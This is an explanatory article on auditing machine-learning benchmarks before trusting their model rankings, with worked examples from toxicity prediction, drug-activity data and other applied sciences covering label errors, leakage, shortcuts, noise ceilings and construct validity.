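# Benchmark Reliability in Machine Learning: Auditing a Benchmark Before Trusting Its Model Rankings in Applied Science

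## What a benchmark is and how it ranks models

A benchmark in machine learning is a dataset with a fixed test portion and a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A model here is a computer procedure, usually fitted to examples beforehand, that takes a description of a case (such as a molecule, a brain scan or a household) and returns a prediction about it. Researchers run several models on the same test cases, score the predictions by the same rule and list the models in order of score, often in a public table called a leaderboard.

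Benchmarking took hold in the late 1980s. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had funded years of overambitious work on artificial intelligence and needed a way to tell whether it was making progress. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka's *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the agency turned to narrow, concrete problems, with public data for building models and unseen data for judging them. Other sciences have since adopted the method. In the CASP contests, which began in 1994, entrants predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins that laboratories have recently determined but not yet made public. Success in CASP helped John Jumper and Demis Hassabis win a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024.

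Scientists outside machine learning now use such rankings to pick a model for their own work and to argue that something can be predicted at all. Both uses go wrong when the benchmark has defects, such as wrong answers in the data, test cases that also occur in the training data, cues that give the answer away, a misleading scoring formula, or too few test cases. An audit is a systematic check of a benchmark's data, splits and scoring for such defects.

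### Building a toxicity benchmark

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a new molecule will kill liver cells before it spends money on that molecule. Technicians take 1,000 molecules from the laboratory's freezer, add each one to a dish of liver cells at a fixed dose, and count the surviving cells two days later. They record a molecule as toxic if fewer than half the cells survive, and as non-toxic otherwise. This recorded answer is the molecule's label. Here, 200 molecules are labeled "toxic" and 800 "non-toxic".

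A technician may swap two tubes and record a wrong answer, which is called a label error. If a technician tests the same molecule twice and enters it once as toxic and once as non-toxic, the result is a label conflict, meaning that the same input has incompatible answers. Repeat tests often disagree near the 50 per cent line, and no model can predict which result a borderline dish will give. The noise ceiling is the best score a perfect model could reach given these errors.

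The next step is the split, which divides the dataset into training, validation and test portions. The models learn from the 700 molecules in the training portion, and their builders compare settings on the 100 in the validation portion. The remaining 200, of which 40 are toxic, form the test portion. The laboratory must keep the test portion separate because a model can get every training molecule right by storing its label, which is no evidence of how it will do on a molecule the laboratory has not yet tested.

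The benchmark compares three models. The first is a neural network with many thousands of adjustable numbers. The second is a linear model, which gives each chemical feature a weight and adds the weights up. The third labels every molecule non-toxic and serves as a baseline, a simple or established method that a new model must beat.

The laboratory then chooses a metric, the formula that turns predictions into a score. It uses accuracy, the share of test molecules whose labels the model predicts correctly. More generally, the error of a model f on n test items is the average of ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where xᵢ is the description of item i, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ is the penalty for a mismatch. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, accuracy is one minus the error.

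| Rank | Model | Right out of 200 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neural network | 168 | 84.0% |
| 2 | Linear model | 165 | 82.5% |
| 3 | Calls everything non-toxic | 160 | 80.0% |

The baseline scores 80 per cent without identifying any toxic molecules, which is a reason to examine the metric before trusting the top-ranked model.

The laboratory already knows the answers for these 200 molecules. It is interested in the molecules its chemists have yet to make, which are the target population. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together make a test score a sound estimate of performance on such unseen cases: the test data must be independent of the models, the items must be independent draws from the target population, and there must be enough items. Molecules from a freezer full of old projects may well fail the second condition.

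### Score and ranking

The table above gives a score, which is an estimate of each model's accuracy, and a ranking, which is a claim about which model is better. A defect in the benchmark can invalidate one without affecting the other.

Suppose the accuracies in the table are the true ones, and a careless clerk then flips 20 of the 200 test labels at random. The network had 168 molecules right. On average 16.8 of those now carry a flipped label and count as wrong, while 3.2 of its 32 mistakes now count as right, so its expected score drops to 77.2 per cent. The same arithmetic takes the linear model to 76.0 and the baseline to 74.0. In general, if a fraction e of yes-or-no labels is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy a has an expected score of

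e + (1 − 2e) × a

which rises with a as long as e is below one half. All three scores are now too low and the expected order is still correct. The gaps have shrunk by a fifth, though, and luck overturns a narrow gap more easily than a wide one. Work at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems takes the tolerance for noise further: according to the institute's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the best policy for benchmarking with unreliable annotators is to collect a single noisy label per item.

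The arithmetic holds only if the errors affect all the models equally. If the clerk had instead filled gaps in the records with the output of an old linear model, the errors would favour the linear model in the comparison.

Now suppose the labels are right, but 40 of the test molecules are also in the training portion because the laboratory bought them twice under different catalogue numbers. This is leakage, where a model is trained on information it would not have in the use the test represents. The network can memorise individual molecules, so it gets all 40 right, but it gets only 128 of the other 160, or 80 per cent. The linear model cannot memorise them and gets 33 of the 40 and 132 of the 160, which is 82.5 per cent on both. Leakage therefore raised only the network's score, and the published table wrongly ranks it above the linear model, which does better on new molecules.

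If both models had memorized the duplicates equally well, both scores would have risen and their order would not have changed. The harm a defect does to a ranking therefore depends less on its size than on whether it helps some models more than others.

Model rankings on real benchmarks often repeat on new data even when scores do not. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* treats this as the main reason benchmarks have worked. In other cases, the ranking is unstable but the general level of the scores is not. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models that predicted how 15-year-olds in a long-running American survey were faring, including their school grades. The organisers later resampled the test set many times, and the winning model for grades changed in more than half of the resamples,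 as Freiesleben and Zezulka report. The best score for grades was only 0.19, on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the average and 1 means perfect. Nobody can say with confidence which model predicted grades best, but the finding that none predicted them well still holds.

### Reliability and validity

A result is reliable if it repeats, for example when researchers retrain the models with different random starting points or draw new test items. It is valid if it means what people take it to mean. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, calls reliability "necessary but insufficient" for validity.

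ClinTox, a public benchmark for drug toxicity, shows how much the two can differ. *MoleculeNet* (2017), a widely used collection of chemistry benchmarks, assembled it from two lists. Drugs with US approval came from one database. Drugs that had failed on safety came from a search of a clinical trials register for trials that had stopped early with an explanation containing "adverse", "toxic" or "death".

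Chemists often write a molecule as a line of characters called a SMILES string, and one molecule can have several correct strings. A ring such as benzene's can be written with alternating single and double bonds or with lowercase letters. Kikuchi, Yoshikai and colleagues (2025), in *Molecular notation can act as a shortcut in AI benchmark evaluation*, found 96 ClinTox entries that used the alternating style throughout. All 96 were toxic, and they made up 85.7 per cent of the toxic entries. This is probably because the two source lists followed different notation conventions, which have nothing to do with the chemistry.

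Kikuchi and colleagues then scored a rule that uses only the notation. Their metric was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic molecule gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The notation rule scored 0.886. A trained model scored 0.967, but its score fell to 0.663 when the researchers rewrote the alternating-style test strings in the lowercase style, leaving the molecules unchanged. A cue that predicts a benchmark's labels but isn't part of the task is called a shortcut.

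The problem also affects the ranking. Kikuchi and colleagues trained one version of a classifier on the strings as ClinTox supplies them and another on an equal mix of both notations. Balanced training cut the average difference between predictions for two spellings of the same molecule from 0.570 to 0.026, as a chemist would want. But on the original ClinTox strings, the balanced version scored 0.811 and the other scored 0.999. The balanced version scored lower in all five repetitions, which used different random seeds. A researcher who picked the ClinTox winner would get the classifier that depends on spelling every time, and could mistake that consistency for evidence that the choice was sound.

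### Three conclusions from one table

Scientists draw three kinds of conclusion from a ranking, and each asks more of the evidence than the one before.

The most modest conclusion to draw from a ranking is "use this model". The toxicity laboratory has two serious candidates and wants the better one for its own molecules. It needs a clean comparison on test items that resemble its future work, and enough of them to tell the candidates apart. It also needs a metric that reflects how much worse it may be to miss a toxic molecule than to discard a harmless one. It doesn't need to know why one model does better, or whether that model would also do better elsewhere. More is required when the model's output decides something about people. For decisions, Freiesleben and Zezulka add conditions on usefulness for the purpose, fairness across subgroups and unwanted side effects.

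The claim that one kind of method is better covers a whole family of models on data nobody has collected yet. One test set cannot establish it, because the ranking may be specific to that test set. The Tox21 Data Challenge, a toxicity prediction contest that ended in 2015, shows this directly because it scored models on twelve laboratory tests, or assays. Ebner, Bartmann and colleagues (2026) rebuilt its leaderboard on the original test set in *Measuring AI Progress in Drug Discovery*. The AUROC figures here come from the 2025 preprint by Ebner and colleagues, who ran every model except the contest winner, DeepTox, five times.

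| Model | Type | Overall, 12 assays | Androgen receptor assay | Mitochondrial membrane assay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTox (2015 winner) | Ensemble of neural networks | 0.846 | 0.807 | 0.942 |
| SNN | Neural network on chemical descriptors | 0.844 | 0.854 | 0.941 |
| Random forest | Decision trees | 0.829 | 0.783 | 0.946 |
| XGBoost | Decision trees | 0.823 | 0.693 | 0.944 |
| Chemprop | Neural network on the molecular graph, plus descriptors | 0.815 | 0.894 | 0.926 |
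| GIN | Neural network on the molecular graph | 0.811 | 0.892 | 0.925 |
| TabPFN | Pretrained model for tables | 0.807 | 0.746 | 0.948 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Language model without task training | 0.703 | 0.625 | 0.765 |

Networks that work on the molecular graph beat every other model by a comfortable margin on the androgen receptor assay, but they come fifth and sixth over all twelve assays. TabPFN is seventh overall and has the highest figure in the last column, although the top five models there are within 0.007 of one another. A claim about a kind of method therefore needs several datasets, more than one reasonable metric and repeated training runs. It also needs comparable effort spent on tuning each model, because comparing a well-tuned network with a neglected random forest measures the difference in tuning.

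A ranking gives little evidence that a phenomenon can be predicted, because some model ranks first even when all of them fail. The claim rests on the score, which is the part of a benchmark result that transfers worst to new data, and on how far that score exceeds a sensible baseline. In the invented example, the network scores four percentage points higher than a baseline that calls every molecule non-toxic. The leak accounts for the whole margin, because on molecules missing from its training data the network is right 80 per cent of the time, the same as the baseline. The label must also stand for the phenomenon. A laboratory that measures cell death in a dish and writes that "toxicity can be predicted" is assuming, without saying so, that its result carries over to harm in patients, such as liver failure.

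Showing that something cannot be predicted is even harder. Freiesleben and Zezulka ask for models varied enough, and data plentiful enough, to come close to the best possible prediction, and for proof that no important feature went unmeasured. The Fragile Families Challenge had 160 submissions, but it recorded 12,942 features for only 4,242 families. When Lundberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the children with their families, they learned that one girl got better grades than predicted thanks to a strong network outside her immediate family, which the survey had not asked about. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude more narrowly that, with the data usually available, predictions of such outcomes are very likely to be poor, especially for young and marginalised people.

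### Why applied fields are exposed

Applied scientists seldom collect data in order to build a benchmark. ClinTox draws on a list of drug approvals and a register of clinical trials. The Fragile Families data exist because sociologists wanted to study children of unmarried parents in large American cities. In *Critical assessment in the age of AI*, Schwartz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that cost, ethics and technical limits often determine what enters a biological dataset. Their clearest example is protein structures. Until a programme that began in 2000 pushed laboratories towards novel structures, more than 70 per cent of newly solved structures were at least 95 per cent similar in sequence to ones already solved. A model tested on them would mostly be tested on proteins very similar to known ones.

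Measurements are also expensive, which keeps datasets small and incomplete. The Tox21 test set has 647 samples, and about a third of the labels in the original dataset are missing. The number of images can also overstate how much data there is. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, 2026) traced the 3,064 images in one of the main public collections of brain-tumour scans to 233 patients.

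Where new data are expensive, a whole field may rely on a few public datasets. Vangala and colleagues found that most of the published work on classifying brain tumours from MRI uses a few public collections. Some papers treat two of these as separate datasets to show that a result generalises, although one contains 82.9 per cent of the other. In drug discovery, later benchmark collections included Tox21 but changed its test molecules, and one of them now records untested compounds as inactive. Researchers have therefore reported "Tox21" scores that are not comparable with each other, and Ebner and colleagues conclude that nobody can say how much toxicity prediction has improved in a decade.

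The best-known tally of the consequences is Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a list that the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan maintain. It covers studies that use a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim, and it counts only leakage, in forms that range from a missing test set to features that stand in for the answer. Their paper *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023) reported 294 affected papers in 17 fields. The May 2024 update lists 41 papers that reported leakage in 30 fields, with 648 papers affected. As of July 2026, this was still the latest count.

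The total of 648 papers does not show how common the problem is, because the reviews behind it found very different rates. A review of legal research contributes 156 of the 171 papers it examined, while a review of neuroimaging found the problem in 18 of 122. Being on the list doesn't prove that a paper's conclusion is false, though some are. In four studies of civil war prediction that compared complex models with logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, the complex models' advantage almost disappeared after Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors. Most of the fields on the list are medical. In AI as Normal Technology's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan attribute this to medicine checking its own literature more closely than other fields do, and they suspect that the total is a vast underestimate.

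## Stating the scientific claim and tracing the benchmark's data

Whether an oddity in a benchmark counts as a defect depends on what the scientist wants to conclude. Suppose a benchmark records how well different drugs kill different lines of laboratory-grown cancer cells, and the same cell lines appear in both the training and test sets. That is fine for a biologist who wants to predict the results of combinations nobody has measured yet, but it is a serious defect for a doctor who wants to predict how a new patient's tumour will respond, because the model was trained on data from every cell line in the test set. The auditor should therefore write down the claim before looking at any scores, since anyone who reads the leaderboard first can easily end up wording the claim to suit the highest score.

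### What the claim should contain

A usable claim names the quantity the model predicts, the target population, what will be new at the time of use, and the decision that depends on the prediction. For the invented liver-cell benchmark, it might read:

> The model predicts whether a molecule, at the laboratory's fixed dose, will kill more than half the liver cells in a dish within two days. The laboratory will apply it to the molecules its chemists make next year. None of these will be in the training data, though many will resemble molecules that are. The laboratory will drop molecules with a high predicted risk without testing them.

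The laboratory will never find out when it has dropped a harmless molecule, so it needs to know beforehand how often the model wrongly flags one.

Medical researchers often do not state which population their claim covers. Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted validation*, observe that many researchers test clinical prediction models on whatever dataset is convenient. They propose the term "targeted validation" for testing a model in the population and setting where doctors will use it. *Targeted Development and Validation of Clinical Prediction Models in Secondary Care Settings* cites a review in which 23 of 50 studies did not describe the population of intended use. One of the studies applied a model from specialist hospitals in general hospitals, where patients were older and the outcome was rarer, and the model severely overestimated their risk.

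Scores can fall sharply as the claim widens. Bernett, Iversen and colleagues (2026), in *Critical evaluation of drug response prediction models with DrEval*, trained models on about 400,000 measured responses of cancer cells to drugs, taken from only 886 cell lines and 545 compounds. When the test set held random pairs of drug and cell line, a rule that used only the average for each drug and each cell line explained 74 per cent of the variation in responses. Bernett and colleagues then subtracted those averages to test what else the models had learned. For unseen cell lines, which stand in for new patients, no model explained as much as 20 per cent of the remaining variation. For cell lines from unseen tissues, none reached 8 per cent. For unseen drugs, the models explained almost nothing even before the subtraction. The researchers concede that limited tuning may have held back the neural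 networks, but simpler tree-based models, which are easier to tune, stayed under the same limits.

### One table of drug activities, four claims

Chemists who predict drug activity often start from ChEMBL, a public database of measurements from papers and patents. A typical record gives a compound, the protein it acts on, and a measure of its strength such as the IC50, the concentration that cuts a biological response by half. Tian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking compound activity prediction for real-world drug discovery applications*, found that ChEMBL mixes two kinds of experiment. In screening assays, chemists test a varied library to find any molecule that works. In lead optimisation, they make close relatives of a promising molecule and look for the best. Each kind accounts for about 1.2 million measurements. These data can support at least four claims, and each needs a different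 test set.

| Claim | What is new | What the test set must contain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model ranks new molecules in a known series | The molecule | Unseen members of series that also occur in training, compared within one assay | Which variant to make next |
| It finds active molecules in new chemical families | The chemical family | Active and inactive molecules that are unlike all training molecules, tested on familiar proteins | Which molecules to buy and screen |
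| It works for new protein targets | The protein | Proteins with no close relative in training | Whether to use it before any measurements exist |
| It will work on future projects | Possibly everything at once | Only measurements made after the last training measurement | Whether to adopt it across a research programme |

A random split is reasonable for the first claim, since the chemist really will have measurements of similar molecules. But the comparison must stay within an assay. Tian and colleagues simulated eight assays in which the correlation between predictions and measurements was 0.41 across the pooled data but averaged 0.28 within single assays. A model can raise its pooled correlation by learning which assays tend to have high values, which doesn't help a chemist choose between two molecules in the same assay.

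For new chemical families, researchers often hold out whole scaffolds, the ring systems at the core of molecules. Guo, Hernandez-Hernandez and Ballester (2025), in *UMAP-based clustering split for rigorous evaluation of AI models for virtual screening*, point out that two different scaffolds often differ by a single atom. A test set can therefore consist entirely of "new" scaffolds and still contain close copies of training molecules, so the auditor needs a measured distance between the two portions. (Building splits to match a claim belongs with the checks for leakage.)

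The protein claim needs similar care. *Topological deep learning for drug–target interaction, virtual screening, and docking scoring* recommends grouping proteins by sequence similarity, with a stated threshold such as 30 or 40 per cent, and holding out whole groups. It also warns that proteins with different sequences can have nearly identical binding sites. In ChEMBL, 39 per cent of the proteins in screening assays occur in only one such assay, while the most common protein occurs in over 900, so an average over all measurements mostly reflects a few frequently tested proteins.

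A split by date is the natural test of a claim about future projects. A 2026 review, *Gaps in AI-Driven Pharmacokinetic Property Prediction for Early Drug Development*, calls it the gold standard but notes that public datasets may not record dates for their molecules. *Beyond unseen entities* (Ru, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a dated split also mixes several changes, since later data may differ in the molecules, the proteins and how laboratories generated the evidence. It recommends reporting how far apart the training and test data are, because a cutoff only a few months back may separate them less than a strict split by chemical structure.

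### Where the data came from

The written claim describes the test set a scientist needs. The provenance check establishes what data the benchmark contains, who collected them, and what people did to them afterwards.

The collector's purpose affects which cases are common in a dataset. The scanned pages in RVL-CDIP, a benchmark for sorting documents, come from lawsuits against tobacco companies. The Fragile Families study sought out unmarried parents, so its families are poorer and more marginalised than the American average, as Freiesleben and Zezulka point out. If the auditor cannot find out who collected the data and why, they cannot be sure that the test items match the target population.

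Inclusion rules affect how hard a benchmark is. The creators of ImageNet, the photograph collection that dominated computer vision for a decade, discarded images whose labels the annotators could not agree on. They also devoted 120 of the 1,000 categories in its contest version to dog breeds, to test fine distinctions. An auditor who doesn't know such rules cannot tell whether a score of 90 per cent comes from a good model or from a test without hard cases. Reused exams raise the same problem. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A good score on it is weak evidence that a language model can handle larger numbers.

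Without a written definition of the label, readers cannot tell what quantity the model predicts. Factor XII is a blood-clotting protein, and drug researchers want to block its activated form, factor XIIa. *Development of an Interpretable QSAR Model for Predicting Coagulation Factor XIIa Inhibitors* (2026) describes a dataset restricted to assays whose descriptions mention the activated form, because ChEMBL's entry for the target did not make clear whether it meant that form. Mixtures of measurement types are harder to notice. Some datasets pool measurements of how tightly a molecule binds to a receptor with measurements of its effect there, although binding strength alone cannot show whether the molecule activates or blocks the receptor.

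Merging sources adds disagreement even when the definition is clear. In *Combining IC50 or Ki Values from Different Sources*, Landrum and Riniker (2024) compared measurements of the same compound against the same protein from different assays in ChEMBL. With minimal checks, 64 per cent of the paired IC50 values differed by more than a factor of two and 27 per cent by more than a factor of ten. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical), was 0.51. They then kept only pairs of assays whose recorded conditions, such as organism and cell type, matched. Tau rose to 0.71, but 13 per cent of the paired values still differed more than tenfold, and the rule discarded almost 99 per cent of the data.

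The same procedure initially gave worse results for Ki, a measure of binding strength that chemists expect to be more comparable between laboratories. Tau fell from 0.43 to 0.27. The researchers traced much of the trouble to 32 assays of one enzyme, all from papers with the same corresponding author. They could confirm this only by going back to the papers, so matching database fields does not replace reading the sources. Where a benchmark merges assays without recording their conditions, small gaps between models are in doubt, because the labels may differ by more than the models do.

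Several datasets can also share one name, as with Tox21, and a score is hard to interpret if the paper doesn't state which version it used. The original contest had 12,060 training compounds. According to Ebner and colleagues, the version in MoleculeNet has at most 8,043, its own test set of 783 compounds and a choice of three new splits. MoleculeNet filled the gaps in the labels with zeros and added a mask, a second table marking which entries to ignore. The Therapeutics Data Commons, another popular collection, appears to have kept the zeros and dropped the mask, which is how untested compounds came to count as inactive.

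Finally, the auditor should try to regenerate the split from the raw data. This takes either the item identifiers for each portion or the code, software versions and random seed. If the split can't be regenerated, no one can search it for leakage or test a newer model on the same items. The choice of split can greatly affect a model's score. In the factor XIIa study, the chosen model had an R² (the share of variation it explained) of 0.76 on the reserved test set, but the average across fifty other splits that also kept scaffolds apart was 0.69 ± 0.15.

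### Whether the test measures the ability in the claim

Even a well-documented dataset may test something other than what its users claim. Psychologists met this problem early because they wanted to measure things like intelligence that nobody can observe directly. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

Bean and colleagues reviewed how the creators of language-model benchmarks deal with construct validity. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences and found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used GPT-4o mini to narrow these to 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445. Nearly all of the 445 articles had at least one weakness. Most (78.2 per cent) defined what they were measuring, but almost half of the definitions were contested. Evidence of construct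 validity appeared in 53.4 per cent of the articles. Only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

These counts are somewhat uncertain. When two reviewers independently coded the same 46 articles, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks from specialist journals, where many chemical and medical ones appear, so it is a poor guide to how common the problems are there.

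Auditors can also test construct validity directly by checking whether benchmarks of the same ability rank models more similarly than benchmarks of different abilities do. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using 53 language models and 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for "knowledge" and "reasoning" agreed with each other about as well as benchmarks within either group did. Sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing an ability did.

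One case was BBQ, a benchmark for social bias that gives a short story about two people and asks a question the story doesn't answer. The correct response is that the answer can't be determined. A model may pick the stereotyped person because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. Some of that correlation may exist because stronger models do better at nearly everything, which Desai and colleagues did not adjust for. Still, BBQ accuracy alone is weak evidence about bias.

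Freiesleben and Zezulka approach the matter from philosophy of science. In their view, validity belongs to the conclusion a scientist draws, so no benchmark is valid or invalid in itself. They write the reasoning as

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A stands for additional assumptions and I is the inference. The scientist states the inference, works out which assumptions it needs, gathers evidence for and against them, and then narrows the inference to what the evidence supports.

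Their treatment of ImageNet shows the last step. Error rates on ImageNet can't be taken as error rates on image classification in general, because models did 11 to 14 per cent worse when other researchers rebuilt the test set by the original method. The models kept roughly the same order, however, so it is reasonable to infer that a model with a better ImageNet score tends to be better at classifying images. Claims about weather forecasting need a further assumption about usefulness. GraphCast, a neural network, beat the leading conventional forecasting system on several measures in the benchmark WeatherBench. But an energy company would also need estimates of uncertainty, which GraphCast does not provide, so its scores are not enough to justify using it to plan power supplies.

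### What chemists should publish, and an objection

Quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) models predict a molecule's effects from its structure. In *Defining the Data set Defines the QSAR Claim*, Nael, Alakonda and Elokely (2026) argue that researchers seldom document the choices they make in preparing data, even though these choices determine what a model learns. A paper may describe its whole treatment of salts, mixtures and mirror-image molecules as "standardized with RDKit", a software package, so readers cannot tell what counts as a duplicate or a new molecule.

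Their remedy is a "data set contract", a set of files to publish with the model. They want journal editors to require at least:

- code that rebuilds the dataset from the raw inputs
- a record linking each submitted structure to the version the model used, with software versions
- the origin of each label, including how the researchers combined measurements
- the split itself, marked with the kind of generalisation it tests
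- measurements of similarity between training and test data
- a log of decisions made by hand

The article is an opinion piece and does not test whether such contracts improve researchers' conclusions. A contract would not make a poor dataset good, since a researcher can fully document a bad merger of assays. But it would let an auditor answer most of the provenance questions in an afternoon, without writing to the authors.

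The curator of a general-purpose benchmark cannot list all its uses in advance, and Nael and colleagues do not ask for this. They let chemists choose their own rules and splits, provided they declare them. The curator describes the data, and the scientist who later relies on a score writes the claim and checks it against that description. Curators can help by supplying several splits, each labelled with what is new in it, as Ru and colleagues propose for drug interactions. WeatherBench goes further and lets users define metrics for their own purposes.

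The objection is stronger against benchmarks of broad abilities such as "reasoning", where users have no agreed list of cases to check the test items against. For this reason, Freiesleben and Zezulka advise keeping benchmarks to specific, well-defined problems. Sometimes no part of a benchmark fits the claim. For example, a chemist who wants to predict next year's projects from a dataset without dates must either collect new test data or make a narrower claim.

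## Checking the labels

A benchmark with a clear purpose and a well-documented history can still contain wrong labels. These lower nearly every model's score, but they change the expected ranking only when some models reproduce them more often than others, which an auditor can check.

### Random errors and errors with a cause

When a share r of the labels on a two-answer test is wrong at random, a model earns a mark if it and the label are both right, and also if both are wrong, because with only two answers two wrong ones must match. For a model with true accuracy a, this gives the formula from the invented toxicity benchmark:

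a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r = r + a(1 − 2r)

The expected gap between two models is therefore the true gap times 1 − 2r, where r is the fraction of wrong labels. The models' expected order stays the same, but the number of items needed to detect the gap grows roughly with 1/(1 − 2r)². A test with 10 per cent wrong labels needs about 1.6 times as many items as a clean one, and a test with 25 per cent needs four times as many.

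Label errors are often systematic, though. An annotator may misread one kind of case every time, or a curator may fill in missing labels with a rule of thumb, and a model trained on labels from the same source can learn the same errors. Suppose again that 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. Model A is right on 95 per cent of items, whether or not their labels are correct. Model B is right on 93 per cent of the correctly labelled items, and on the mislabelled items it predicts the same wrong label 40 per cent of the time.

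| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on correctly labelled items | 95% | 93% |
| Share of wrong labels it repeats | 5% | 40% |
| True accuracy | 95.0% | 89.7% |
| Benchmark score | 86.0% | 87.7% |

B's score is 0.9 × 93 + 0.1 × 40 = 87.7, and its true accuracy is 0.9 × 93 + 0.1 × 60 = 89.7. B ranks first on the benchmark although A's true accuracy is 5.3 points higher.

The same arithmetic works for any pair of models. If w is the share of wrong labels that a model repeats, its score on a two-answer test is

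a + r(2w − 1)

so a rival that repeats more of the wrong labels gains 2r times the difference in w. In the example that is 2 × 0.1 × 0.35, or 7 points, which wipes out A's lead and leaves B 1.7 points ahead. Since w cannot differ by more than 1, label errors cannot reverse a true gap larger than 2r. Smaller gaps are exposed. On a test with 5 per cent wrong labels, half a point of true advantage disappears if the rival repeats just five more of every hundred wrong labels.

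If two models give the same answer to an item, they get the same mark whatever its label is, so the label can't affect their order. To check their ranking, an expert therefore needs to relabel only the items on which they disagree, without seeing the recorded label or knowing which model gave which answer. In the example, if the models' mistakes are otherwise unrelated, they disagree on about 14 per cent of the items. Among these, the recorded label is correct 61 per cent of the time when only A is right and 93 per cent of the time when only B is right. An expert would spot that imbalance after relabelling a few dozen items.

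To estimate r itself, the auditor needs a random sample from the whole test set, because items on which models disagree tend to be harder and may have more label errors than usual.

### The noise ceiling for measurements

Many scientific labels are measurements, and a second measurement of the same thing rarely gives the same number. Treat each label as a true value plus an error that has nothing to do with it. A perfect model predicts the true value, so it misses every label by exactly the error. R² is 1 minus the average squared miss divided by the variance of the labels, and its highest possible value is therefore

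1 − (variance of the noise) / (variance of the observed labels)

If the labels have a standard deviation of 1.0 and their measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the ceiling on R² is 1 − 0.25/1.0 = 0.75. An auditor can estimate the error variance from items measured twice, by averaging the squared differences within pairs and halving the result. The repeats should come from as many laboratories as the labels do, since two runs in the same laboratory share its systematic errors.

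Landrum and Riniker's comparison of drug measurements in ChEMBL allows a rough estimate of the ceiling for merged assays. Chemists put potency on a logarithmic scale, where one unit is a tenfold difference. With minimal checks, 27 per cent of the paired IC50 values differed by more than one unit. If the errors followed a bell curve, each measurement would have an error of about 0.64 units, and a dataset with a standard deviation of 1.0 would have a ceiling of about 0.59. Among assays with matching conditions, 13 per cent of the pairs differed by more than one unit, which implies an error of about 0.47 and a ceiling of 0.78.

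These figures are crude because the errors do not follow a bell curve. In the unmatched data, 64 per cent of pairs differ by more than a factor of two, which implies an error of only 0.46. A minority of pairs disagree widely and the rest agree fairly well. Still, errors in a merged dataset could plausibly lower a perfect model's R² by 0.2 to 0.4, far more than the usual gap between two good models.

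The ceiling also depends on how spread out the labels are. A chemist who compares closely related compounds in one series sees a narrower range of strengths. If the standard deviation of those strengths is 0.7 and the error is still 0.5, the ceiling drops from 0.75 to 0.49. A ceiling calculated for a whole database therefore doesn't carry over to a single project.

A score above the ceiling is a warning sign that either the noise estimate is too high or the models have learned something about the errors, such as which laboratory tends to report high values. RVL-CDIP, the collection of scanned pages from tobacco lawsuits, is an example where the labels are categories. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports that 3.84 per cent of its documents are labelled with one category but belong in another. If the test portion has the same rate, a model that always chose the right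 category could score at most 96.2 per cent. The best reported score is 98.8 per cent, so that model would have to be repeating at least two thirds of these wrong labels.

### Confident learning

Checking every label by hand is slow, so researchers have looked for ways to decide which labels to check first. The best-known method is confident learning, which compares each label with a model's predictions. On the 1,000 molecules of the invented toxicity benchmark, it would work as follows.

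1. **Predict every item out of sample.** The auditor divides the molecules into five parts, trains a model on four and predicts the fifth, then repeats this until every molecule has a predicted probability of being toxic. A model that had trained on a molecule could simply return its recorded label, right or wrong.
2. **Set a threshold for each class.** The threshold for "toxic" is the average probability of "toxic" among the molecules with that label, say 0.60. For "non-toxic" it is, say, 0.85. Separate thresholds matter because models are often less sure about the rarer class.
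3. **Count the likely errors.** Suppose 400 of the 800 molecules labelled non-toxic pass one of the thresholds, 385 as non-toxic and 15 as toxic. Of the 200 labelled toxic, 100 pass, 95 as toxic and 5 as non-toxic. Scaling each group up to its full size gives 30 and 10 likely errors, or 4 per cent of the dataset.
4. **Rank and review.** For each molecule, the auditor subtracts the highest probability of any other class from the probability of the recorded one. The 40 molecules with the lowest results go to human reviewers, who decide.

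The method assumes that the chance of a given mistake depends on the true class and not on the individual item. For example, annotators may often mislabel tigers as cheetahs and rarely as CD players, but the method assumes that each mistake is equally likely for every tiger.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller applied this method to ten popular datasets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), the study that brought label errors to wide attention. They showed each flagged item to five paid online workers and confirmed an error if fewer than three agreed with the recorded label, though for the two largest datasets they checked only a sample of the flagged items.

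| Dataset | Content | Labels wrong | Flagged items that reviewers confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 0.54% | 20% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 1.09% | 88% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 1.35% | 90% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 1.54% | 19% |
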